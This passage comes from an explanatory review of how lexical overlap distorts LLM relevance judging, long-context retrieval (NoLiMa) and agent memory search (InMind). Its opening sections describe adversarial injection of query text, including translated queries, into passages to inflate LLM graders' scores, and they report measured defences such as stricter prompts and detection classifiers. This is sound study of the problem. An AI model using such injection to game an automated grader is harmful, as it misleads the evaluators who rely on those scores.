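If graders only matched strings of letters, translating the inserted query should remove most of its effect. A preliminary study by Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested this with queries in English and seven other languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Vietnamese. The table shows how often two open models overrated passages.

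| Grader | Nothing inserted | Query in English | Query in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 25% to 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 30% to 36% |

Translated queries had about the same effect as English ones, and GPT-OSS-20B made slightly more errors with Vietnamese than with English. The models evidently matched the question across languages, so shared strings can't fully explain the effect. The increases are modest, at 3 to 12 percentage points. Vo and colleagues also report baselines of 19% and 23%, which would make the increases 3 points larger.

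### How grading errors can favor a keyword system

A grader that is too generous can distort a comparison because systems differ in how many false matches they return. It does little harm if it raises every system's score equally. In an invented example, a keyword system and a meaning-based system each return ten passages for the same query. The grader labels half of the false matches relevant and misses half of the relevant passages that use words other than the query's.

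| Type of passage | Keyword system | Meaning-based system | Share the grader labels relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, with the query's words | 5 | 4 | All |
| Relevant, in other words | 0 | 2 | Half |
| Irrelevant, with the query's words | 4 | 2 | Half |
| Irrelevant, without them | 1 | 2 | None |
| Precision with correct labels | 0.5 | 0.6 | – |
| Precision with the grader's labels | 0.7 | 0.6 | – |

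Precision is the share of the ten passages labelled relevant. The meaning-based system is better, but the grader ranks the keyword system first. Two false matches inflate the keyword system's score. The meaning-based system gains one false match and loses one relevant passage, so its score stays the same. If the grader still made the false matches but missed no relevant passages, the two systems would tie at 0.7.

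Some real graders favor keyword search. Meng and colleagues found that graders made from two families of re-rankers, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, tended to overestimate the performance of BM25, a keyword search method. UMBRELA, a stronger grader, estimated BM25's performance accurately, so stronger graders do not necessarily have this bias.

### When the search system contains the grader

For stronger graders, bias toward search systems that use language models is better documented than bias toward passages stuffed with query words. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that a grader's labels are just another model's ranking scores and cannot serve as a gold standard. If a system uses the same model to rank passages, the evaluation is circular. In an extreme example from Dietz and colleagues, BM25 would have perfect precision if its own top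 ten results defined what is relevant.

Dietz and colleagues measured circularity with 60 search systems submitted to TREC's 2024 track. With the original results, UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs. Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the opposite order, was therefore 0.84. When Dietz and colleagues re-ranked every system's results by UMBRELA's labels, the disagreement rose to 18% of pairs and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.44.

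The re-ranking did improve the results, as measured by human labels, so it makes sense to use a good grader inside a search system. But we can't then use the same grader to measure the improvement. Twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 in nDCG with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests almost perfect rankings. With human labels, they scored between 0.68 and 0.72. This is close to a worst case, because the same labels determined both the ranking and the score.

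Training can create the same problem less visibly. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a retriever trained on a grader's labels learns to return what that grader accepts. If the grader accepts passages stuffed with query words, the retriever may learn to prefer them, and the grader will then score the retriever highly for returning them.

### Safeguards that researchers have measured

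A stricter prompt can help, but it may make ordinary grading worse. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give the top grade of 3 to passages with unrelated content, and to give a 0 if that content was harmful. On two TREC collections, GPT-4o had given the top grade to about 42% of relevant passages with unrelated sentences inserted. With the stricter prompt, it gave that grade to only 10% to 11% of them. However, the average difference between GPT-4o's grades and the human ones grew by 13% on one collection and 22% on the other.

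Tamber and Lin also trained a small classifier to detect inserted text before grading. It missed at most 2.2% of the passages with an inserted query and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of ordinary passages. A second version, which differed only in the unrelated sentences used to train it, missed up to 11.6% of the inserted queries and wrongly flagged 12.6% of the passages in a collection of financial questions and answers. Such a filter therefore needs testing on the collection where it will be used.

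Vo and colleagues tested a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious text. The standard version usually left inserted queries in place, because a query doesn't look like an attempt to manipulate the grader. A version adapted to look for queries removed nearly all exact copies but missed some reworded ones. In manual checks, the filter sometimes deleted legitimate text when nothing had been inserted.

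A model's confidence is not a useful sign of error. In Yu and colleagues' tests on one collection, Gemma's confidence averaged 98.7% when it correctly accepted a passage and 98.9% when it wrongly accepted one. Yes-or-no labels had fewer overrating errors than four-point grades, so they may help if an evaluation doesn't need fine distinctions.

Alaofi and colleagues recommend routinely testing graders with passages stuffed with query words, much as organizers use questions with known answers to check human assessors. These tests need no new human labels. They should also include Yu and colleagues' sentences that answer the query in different words, to catch relevant text that the grader misses. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving some models for evaluation and having people label a sample independently. They advise against only asking people to approve the grader's labels, because reviewers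 tend to accept them.

### Why the ranking of systems can still be right

The best argument for using graders is that evaluations usually compare systems, and errors on single passages can average out over many queries. On five TREC collections, Meng and colleagues found that UMBRELA's kappa with the assessors was only 0.42 to 0.50, but its rankings of the submitted systems had a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 with the assessors' rankings. Those tau values are for systems scored by mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant passages early. With MRR, which depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage, tau was lower, at 0.77 to 0.87.

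Fernandes and colleagues found a similar pattern with three language models and 15 search systems. All the models graded too generously, and kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. Yet tau was often above 0.90 for nDCG and MRR, and the models' rankings were sometimes closer to the combined human ranking than an individual expert's was. The results were less reliable for precision and recall in the top ten. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites the same difference between measures on other Brazilian collections.

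High correlations can be easy to achieve when systems differ a lot in quality. Saha and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which tau dropped to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. Graders are therefore more reliable for separating good systems from poor ones than for choosing between two strong ones, which developers often need to do.

### Grading with word-matching programs

A grading method from November 2026 is based on word matching. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) have Claude Opus 5.5 write short programs for each query. These programs then grade every passage without calling a language model. For "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organization's name and for a sentence that combines a word for founding with a likely year. It also checks how much of the passage is about something else.

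The method averages the grades that three programs give each passage, then rounds down because the programs tend to grade too high. One passage mentions the Salvation Army but not when it was founded. The programs gave it 1, 0 and 1, and the average of 0.67 rounded down to 0, which matched the human grade.

On three TREC collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it graded passages directly. The programs' rankings of the systems submitted to TREC had a tau of 0.87 to 0.94 with the official rankings. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and grading cost nothing more. But the researchers had used two of the three collections to develop the method and the third for a pilot, so the comparison with Sonnet may somewhat favor the programs.

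The programs can work because Claude can often predict what an answer should contain. A passage that only repeats the question would lack the founding year, so it should get at most a 1. This advantage would shrink for a company's private documents, where the model writing the program can't predict the answer. A person can also read the programs to check and correct which words they count as evidence.

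## Long contexts: finding a fact that shares no words with the question

A model can also have to judge relevance without a search system, for example when someone pastes a whole book into the context and asks about one detail. The model then has to find the relevant sentence while it writes the answer. The usual test is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Many models get nearly every question right, even in very long texts.

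In the original needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find a fact, called the needle, in a long text. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) found in *NOLIMA* that the needle contains about 90% of the question's words. A model can therefore find it by matching words, so a high score doesn't show that the model could find a fact worded differently.

### How NoLiMa removes the matching words

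In the NoLiMa test, the needle contains only about 7% of the question's words. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki. In a two-hop version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles depend on common sense, such as knowing that a vegan cannot eat fish-based meals.

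The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books in random order, so a model can't rely on having memorized a book. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences with words similar to the questions' keywords. They also used Llama 3.3 70B to search for passages that might support a different answer, then checked those passages by hand. NoLiMa has 58 pairs of needle and question and places each needle at 26 evenly spaced positions in each of five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 tests at each context length.

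Some models might fail because they don't know where the opera house is, so Modarressi and colleagues compare each model with its own results on short texts. They average each pair's accuracy over the five haystacks at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, take the best of the three averages, and then average over all 58 pairs to get the base score:

$$\text{base}=\frac{1}{58}\sum_{i=1}^{58}\max_{L\in\{250,\,500,\,1000\}}s_i(L)$$

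Here $s_i(L)$ is the accuracy on pair $i$ at length $L$. The effective length is the longest tested length at which the model's score stays above 85% of its base score. GPT-4o has a base score of 99.3%, so its threshold is 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000 tokens. Taking the best of three results raises the base score a little, so the measured decline is slightly too large.

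The table shows six of the twelve models that they tested in early 2025. All of these models are now old.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 8,000 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 2,000 | 97.3% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 2,000 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
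| Command R+ | 128,000 | Under 1,000 | 90.9% | 66.3% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 4,000 | 87.6% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 1,000 | 76.7% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 14.2% |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models scored at most half their base score. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 2,000 tokens on NoLiMa but 32,000 on RULER, a long-context test in which questions and needles share many more words.

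### Putting the shared words back

Unlike ordinary needles, NoLiMa's require an inference and share no words with the question. To separate the effects of these two differences, Modarressi and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on two other versions of the question. The direct version contains the needle's keyword, such as the opera house, so the model needs no inference. The multiple-choice version adds four names to the original question, one from the needle and three from elsewhere in the haystack. The model still has to connect the opera house with Dresden, but the question and the needle have a name in common.

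| Length in tokens | Direct | One-hop | One-hop, multiple choice | Two-hop | Two-hop, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 98.3% | 84.1% | 98.7% | 57.4% | 96.3% |
| 16,000 | 98.5% | 73.2% | 97.4% | 42.7% | 94.6% |
| 32,000 | 98.5% | 56.2% | 93.1% | 25.9% | 87.2% |

When given four names to look up, the model made most of the inferences it had seemed unable to make. This is good evidence that its main difficulty was finding the needle. The options also help in other ways, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time and the model has only four characters to check.

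Shared words can also mislead a model. In another experiment, Modarressi and colleagues added a distractor, an irrelevant sentence containing a keyword from the question, such as "Dresden". This cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. In short texts, the distractor lowered the base score from 99.3% to 93.8% for GPT-4o and from 97.3% to 84.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### The attention account

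Modarressi and colleagues explain the decline by attention, the operation through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The model gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$, which is higher the better the token matches what the model is looking for. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Every extra token adds to the denominator and so takes some weight away from the needle. Suppose irrelevant tokens score 0, and the needle's keyword scores 10 if it also occurs in the question but 6 if it is only associated with the question. These scores are invented, and a real model combines many attention heads over many layers, but they show why a longer context weakens a poor match more than a strong one.

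| Needle's keyword | Weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens | Weight among 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs in the question (score 10) | 96% | 41% |
| Only associated with it (score 6) | 29% | 1% |

To test whether length matters apart from the needle's position, Modarressi and colleagues placed needles only within the last 2,000 tokens and varied how much text came before, so the range of distances between needle and question was the same at every length. On two-hop questions, accuracy fell as the total length grew but hardly depended on where the needle was within those 2,000 tokens, which fits the idea that more tokens compete for attention. Position mattered more on one-hop questions.

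Word order also affected accuracy. Needles that mention the landmark before the character ("the Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives") were harder than those that mention the character first. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its representation of the opera house can include Yuki only if her name has already appeared. Both results are indirect evidence because they come from accuracy, and Modarressi and colleagues leave a closer study of the mechanism to later work.

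Reasoning before answering improved accuracy but did not solve the problem. At 32,000 tokens, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 56.2% to 60.6% on one-hop questions and from 25.9% to 34.3% on two-hop ones. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. In principle, a model could list Dresden's landmarks and look for each one, which would turn the task into word matching. Modarressi and colleagues think reasoning helps little because each question contains only one clue and cannot be broken into simpler steps.

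### How much of the drop comes from length alone?

Long inputs can lower accuracy even when the model can easily find the facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split ordinary mathematics, question-answering and coding problems into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct.

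With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24%. Across models and tasks, the losses ranged from 14% to 85%. Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues replaced the irrelevant essays in the input with blank space, and even when they masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Masked tokens can't compete for attention, so the likely cause of that loss is the greater distance between the evidence and the question.

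NoLiMa's controls allow a rough estimate of how much length matters there. On one-hop questions at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B fell 44 points short of a perfect score, but only 7 points short in the multiple-choice version, which supplies a name to match. In that version, length and the inference together account for only those 7 points, about a sixth of the original shortfall. The two-hop questions give a similar share, 13 points out of 74. Correcting for lucky guesses raises both shares to a little over a fifth.

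The figure for GPT-4o is comparable. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, it lost at most 8.5 points on any of Du and colleagues' four tasks, compared with 30 points on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens. Length alone could explain a larger share of the loss in smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 63 points on NoLiMa, and a loss like the one on the general-knowledge problems would explain perhaps a third of that. All these comparisons are loose because the tasks differ.

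Most of the loss, though, appears only when the text is long and the fact shares no words with the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 97.3% in short texts without shared words and 98.5% in long texts with them, so neither length nor a lack of shared words lowers the score much by itself.

### Newer models on the same needles

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested newer models in October 2026. They used two of NoLiMa's needle groups, about a vegan and a lactose-intolerant person, in haystacks of 10,000 to 1 million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). The one-hop question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question is who cannot eat brandade, which is made with salted cod. Each pair of figures gives one-hop accuracy, then two-hop accuracy.

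| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 69% | 100% / 81% | 100% / 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 88% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 100% | 100% / 56% | 100% / 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% / 63% | 88% / 50% | 50% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 88% | 100% / 81% | Too long for the model |

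GPT-5 found nearly all of these needles, and Gemini 3 Flash found the one-hop needles at every length. But GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, missed half of the one-hop needles at a million characters, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 56% and 50% at 700,000. Each score is based on 16 cases, so one case changes it by about 6 points and small differences are not meaningful.

These scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones because the new test appears to be easier. GPT-4o scored 94% and 88% on the new test at 500,000 characters (about 120,000 tokens), but its score on the full NoLiMa had already fallen to 70% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 might therefore still have trouble with other NoLiMa needles. It is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

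The same study includes a test in which the question does share words with the facts. For example, the model has to identify which smart wearable a Mumbai-based company launched, using one planted sentence that names a company's new smart wearable and another that gives the company's location as Mumbai. Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on such questions at up to 700,000 characters, even though it had to combine two facts. This test is also easier than one with a haystack of novels because its irrelevant sentences are short, unrelated facts. Still, the contrast with Sonnet 4.5's 56% and 50% suggests that length alone is not the main problem for newer models either.

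Banerjee and colleagues also found that two-hop accuracy rose by an average of 12 points when the prompt asked for up to three sentences of reasoning as well as the answer and the line it came from, rather than the answer and line alone. The gains were much smaller on one-hop questions, where several models were already near the maximum.

### Is the problem in search or in reading?

The title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper refers to retrieval by a separate search system. In their main comparison, three models answered 50 questions about news articles. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. In one condition, the model received all the articles it needed plus 20 others. In the other, it received the best chunks an embedding search found among 609 articles.

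| Model | Needed articles and 20 others | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 66% |

On a larger set of 2,255 questions, the top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%, so the search was a serious bottleneck. But the comparison favors the long context, because someone had already picked out the right articles for it. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as the effect of searching the whole collection. Models can also miss facts that are in their context. On the NoLiMa needles, Sonnet 4.5 missed the needed sentence about half the time in the longest texts.

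Some kinds of search cope better than others with the lack of shared words between NoLiMa's questions and needles. Banerjee and colleagues split a million-character haystack into 5,671 lines and counted how many top-ranked lines a system would have to keep to include the needle for every one-hop question. The count was 307 for BM25, 104 for an embedding model, and 1 for Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which reordered the lines the embedding model had found. Each count is set by the lowest-ranked of a handful of needles, so BM25 and the embedding model may rank typical needles much higher.

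The re-ranker did less well when it had to find two sentences for a two-hop question, for instance that a character is vegan and that brandade contains fish. It then needed 149 lines, compared with 920 for the embedding model and 1,061 for BM25. The sentence about brandade shares a word with the question, so the sentence about the vegan character is probably harder to find. A re-ranker can connect being vegan with not eating fish, but connecting it with brandade takes another step.

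### Retrieved and random distractors

Retrieving a few chunks before answering shortens the input, but experiments with short contexts found that the chunks a search system picks are also the most distracting. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds on NoLiMa. They always included the chunk with the needle and added either highly ranked chunks from the search or the same number of random ones. The retrieved chunks lowered accuracy more, and the gap widened as they added more. Since both versions had the same number of chunks, length doesn't explain the difference. However, the ranking reflects similarity in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared words.

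UNREAL uses the answering model itself to search the context. It splits the context into chunks of about 140 tokens, computes the model's internal vectors for each chunk, and compares them with vectors for the question. The model then answers using only the highest-ranked chunks. Training adjusts fewer than 500,000 new parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model from NVIDIA, from 1.0% to 24.8%, but the system still got three quarters of the questions wrong. Keeping more chunks raised accuracy at first, because the needle was more likely to be among them, but then lowered it as distractors accumulated.

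Kinderman and colleagues also ranked the chunks using the untrained model's attention vectors, and this identified the needle more often than chance. So the model has some information about where the needle is, even at lengths where it almost never answers correctly.

### Changing the positions of tokens

Another remedy uses that information without removing any text. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) changed how the model encodes token positions. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which splits each token's attention vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others, and over a long distance the fast pairs complete many full turns, so they no longer give a consistent signal of distance. In one typical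 setup, 53 of 64 pairs still give a consistent signal at 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000.

The method runs the model twice:

1. In the first run, it uses a few attention heads to rank the sentences by how strongly the question attends to them.
2. In the second run, tokens in low-ranked sentences advance the position count by less than one on the fast pairs. This brings the relevant sentences closer to the question, as far as those pairs are concerned.

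The method raised average NoLiMa accuracy by 9 to 18 points over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared it, on Qwen2.5-7B, with two ways of using a separate re-ranker and with a version in which they marked the needle by hand instead of doing the first run.

| Method for Qwen2.5-7B | Average NoLiMa accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 28.5% |
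| Move the most relevant chunks next to the question | 39.9% |
| Keep only the five most relevant chunks | 41.1% |
| Adjust positions, using the model's attention heads | 46.1% |
| Adjust positions, using hand-marked needles | 47.3% |

Using attention heads to mark the needle worked almost as well as marking it by hand, which again suggests that the model can partly locate a needle it fails to use. At 32,000 tokens the method was weaker, raising accuracy from 17.2% to 29.1%, and hand-marking would have added another 5.7 points. Even with hand-marked needles, average accuracy stayed below 50%, so most of the remaining errors must have some other cause. A model this small may often fail to make the inference.

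The gains don't prove that distance was the problem, because squeezing irrelevant tokens into fewer positions also blurs their order, which Zhang and colleagues suspect makes them less distracting. They chose the attention heads using other samples from NoLiMa, so the gains may be smaller on real documents. On two ordinary question-answering tasks from RULER, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only about one point.

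### Tagging the text

The simplest remedy works even for models available only through an API. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) added labels to the haystack, such as marking a name as a person, and defined the labels in the prompt. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with extended reasoning on. Each pair of figures gives NoLiMa accuracy at 250 tokens, then at 32,000.

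| Input | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 81.2% / 32.7% | 94.7% / 45.6% |
| Plain text with label definitions in the prompt | 91.3% / 36.5% | 97.1% / 49.9% |
| Labels from ordinary entity-recognition software, with definitions | 88.8% / 34.6% | 95.1% / 47.9% |
| Labels based on NoLiMa's own keywords, with definitions | 87.5% / 38.5% | 95.2% / 52.4% |

The best results at 32,000 tokens came from labels that Pal and colleagues based on the keywords in NoLiMa's needles. A real user wouldn't know in advance what kind of fact the answer depends on, so these results are an optimistic estimate. Ordinary labels added only about two points, less than the definitions did without any labels in the text. The definitions also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 points at 250 tokens, where there is almost no text to search. Much of their benefit may therefore come from hinting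 at the kind of connection to look for.

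## Agent memory: facts that do not resemble the request

The NoLiMa tests always put the needed fact somewhere in the model's input. An assistant used for months usually stores old conversations outside the input, so a search has to find the right fact before the model can use it.

### How an agent writes, stores and retrieves memories

Most memory systems work in three steps. They write records of what the user said, store them, and retrieve a few when a new request arrives. The retrieved records go into the model's prompt. *MemFail* (2026) compares four systems:

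| System | Writes | Stores | Retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | The conversation, word for word | A list of turns | Turns with the most similar embeddings |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted by a language model | Separate facts, which the model can update or delete | Facts with the most similar embeddings |
| A-MEM | Descriptive notes by a language model | Linked notes | Notes with the most similar embeddings |
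| StructMem | People, things and their relations | A graph | The part of the graph around the people and things in the request |

The systems differ a lot in what they store, but much less in how they retrieve it. Each can retrieve a record only if it resembles the request or is linked to it.

### The assumption behind the search

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that a needed memory will resemble the request. In its main example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but neither message mentions almonds.

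For a request $q$ and a set of stored memories $M$, a typical system computes

$$\hat{M}=\text{Retrieve}(M,q),\qquad a=\text{LLM}(q,\hat{M})$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the small set of retrieved memories and $a$ is the answer. The language model can identify what macarons contain, but it receives only $\hat{M}$, which the search has already selected as relevant using much less information about baking.

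The assumption would be trivially true if the search could run a full language model on every stored memory. Li and colleagues therefore limit it to the efficient similarity scores that deployed systems use.

They call a memory and a request an implicit association if the pair meets three conditions:

- Necessity: a safe, correct or appropriate answer depends on the memory.
- Semantic distance: the two texts are far apart in wording, embedding and topic.
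- Knowledge bridge: some background knowledge connects them.

Another example is a cat owner who asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, but the request doesn't mention animals.

### From 1,000 candidates to 125 tasks

InMind, the resulting benchmark, draws on public sources such as food-allergy guidance, drug labels and workplace safety rules. Li and colleagues sampled 3,380 passages and had language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn suitable ones into tasks. Each task has a message containing a personal fact, a direct question about that fact, an indirect request that the fact should affect, and an explanation of the connection. The researchers instructed the models to write the message and the indirect request so that they shared only function words, if any.

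This produced 1,000 candidates, which then went through three filters:

1. BM25 and MiniLM scored how well each fact matched its indirect request. Li and colleagues discarded the 700 candidates that either method marked as an obvious match. (This MiniLM is an embedding model, not the re-ranker of the same name.)
2. A language model removed facts that contradicted the background conversation, such as a pet cat when the user had said they had no pets.
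3. Experts checked that the connection was correct, that it materially changed the answer and that the request gave no obvious hint. They could revise or reject a task.

The second and third filters reduced the remaining 300 candidates to 113. Experts wrote another 12 tasks for subjects with few public sources, which brought the total to 125.

### Finding the cause of a failure

An assistant that gives the allergic user an ordinary macaron recipe may have failed for one of three reasons, and InMind has a separate check for each.

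| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The system never stored the allergy | Ask directly what the user is allergic to |
| The model doesn't know that macarons contain almonds | Put the allergy and the request in the same prompt |
| The search didn't retrieve the allergy | Look for it in the retrieved text, without considering the answer |

Every task uses the same background of 47 conversations from LongMemEval. The personal fact comes at the end of the ninth conversation, and the other 38 follow before the test. GPT-5-mini both writes and judges the answers. An indirect answer passes if it gives the expected warning or advice and the model's context contained the fact.

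### What the memory systems missed

When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-5-mini passed 84.0% of the tasks, so missing knowledge can explain few of the failures. The table shows the results when a system had to retrieve the fact. In each pair of figures, the first is for MiniLM and the second is for a larger OpenAI embedding model. Plain search runs over the raw conversation turns.

| System | Correct when asked directly | Fact retrieved for the indirect request | Indirect request passed |
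|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 76.0% / 76.8% | 2.4% / 6.4% | 3.2% / 6.4% |
| A-RAG | 97.6% / 93.6% | 5.6% / 11.2% | 4.8% / 7.2% |
| xMemory | 84.8% / 91.2% | 3.2% / 6.4% | 4.8% / 6.4% |
| A-Mem | 99.2% / 100.0% | 2.4% / 12.0% | 6.4% / 9.6% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 93.6% / 96.0% | 0.8% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 5.6% |
| MemoryOS | 87.2% / 96.8% | 2.4% / 7.2% | 8.0% / 14.4% |
| Plain embedding search | 92.0% / 97.6% | 0.8% / 6.4% | 9.6% / 16.0% |
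| Plain BM25 search | 53.6% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

The six memory systems had usually stored the fact and could find it when asked for it, but they rarely retrieved it when the request was indirect. None passed more than 14.4% of the tasks, while plain search with the larger embedding passed 16.0%.

In the macaron task, xMemory correctly recalled the allergy when asked about it. But when asked for a recipe, it recommended 110 grams of almond flour without a nut warning. It also suggested a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", so the search had apparently retrieved a different memory about food.

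### Larger embeddings and repeated searching

The larger model's embeddings have 3,072 numbers, and MiniLM's have 384. All six memory systems retrieved the needed fact more often with the larger model, and five of them passed more tasks, though the gain was at most eight tasks out of 125. Li and colleagues think training gave the larger model some useful associations, such as the one between grapefruit and the drugs it interacts with. But many of the connections in InMind come from legal, religious or medical rules, and ordinary text may seldom mention the connected facts together.

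A-RAG lets a language model plan keyword and embedding searches, read the results and search again, for up to 15 rounds. Even with this extra searching, it passed only 4.8% of the tasks with MiniLM and 7.2% with the larger embedding.

Choosing what to search for is difficult. If the user asks about lilies, a search for "what could make lilies dangerous to this user?" still doesn't resemble a note about a cat. The model first has to identify cats as a possible concern and then search for a pet. It might also need to check for birds, toddlers and allergic housemates before it has any evidence that one of them matters.

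A-RAG used its default question-answering prompt, so its score may understate what repeated searching can do. In *MemCog* (2026), instructions to reason proactively about memory raised recall in the top five results from 44.9% to 59.5%. *MemCog* used a different test and memory structure, but its result suggests that a model can learn to make more of these guesses.

### How much of the gap did the filter create?

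The first filter removed tasks that BM25 or MiniLM could solve easily, so these two methods fail partly because of how the tasks were selected. Eight of the 15 retrieval setups used one of them. Li and colleagues correctly point out that the filters did not use any system's answers. But for plain search with MiniLM, the filter used much the same scores that later determined what the system retrieved.

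The seven setups with the larger embedding are better evidence because that model was not used for filtering. Li and colleagues also tested BGE-small, another embedding model not used for filtering, and it placed the needed memories no closer to the requests than the other memories. But embedding models probably make many of the same errors, so filtering with MiniLM is likely to lower other models' scores too. Running the larger embedding on the 700 discarded candidates would show by how much.

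Because of the filter, InMind also doesn't measure how often an assistant would miss a needed fact in ordinary use. Even though the prompt banned shared content words, 70% of the candidates gave the search an obvious cue. The results apply only to those of the remaining 30% that passed the later checks.

### Passing without the memory

Plain search with MiniLM retrieved the needed fact in one task but was marked as passing 12. Since a pass requires the fact to be in the context, at least 11 of these passes appear to be judging errors.

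In the macaron task, for example, A-RAG with MiniLM didn't retrieve the allergy, but its answer still warned that macarons contain almonds and eggs and advised caution "if anyone has allergies". The model can give this warning from general knowledge. Experts checked 100 of GPT-5-mini's verdicts on indirect requests and found 15 errors, all of them passes that should have been failures, so the retrieval systems' true scores are probably even lower than the table shows.

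A general warning can still protect the user, however. When GPT-5-mini judged only the answers and ignored what the system had retrieved, the scores changed considerably:

| Setup | Original rule | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| A-RAG, larger embedding | 7.2% | 29.6% |
| MemoryOS, larger embedding | 14.4% | 26.4% |
| Plain search, MiniLM | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| Plain search, BM25 | 9.6% | 18.4% |

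Plain search with MiniLM almost never found the fact, so its 21.6% score suggests that a model can pass about a fifth of the tasks without any memory of the user. When only the answers are scored, the gap between having the fact in the prompt and using the best retrieval system is still 56 points, down from 68 under the original rule.

Another weakness is that GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers, and a model may favor answers that resemble its own. Li and colleagues consider the lack of an independent judge their most significant methodological gap. But GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in every setup, so this bias should affect them all similarly. In the expert check, the answer-only verdicts were wrong in nine cases out of 100, far too few to explain a 56-point gap.

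### Different topics as well as different words

The canine passage in the grape example shares no words with "can dogs eat grapes", but a good embedding could find it because the topic is the same. A nut allergy and a macaron recipe differ in both wording and topic, so even an embedding that ignored wording could reasonably place them far apart.

InMind therefore shows a general limit of similarity search. It is not evidence that these systems rely on a lexical overlap shortcut, because an embedding without that bias could fail in the same way.

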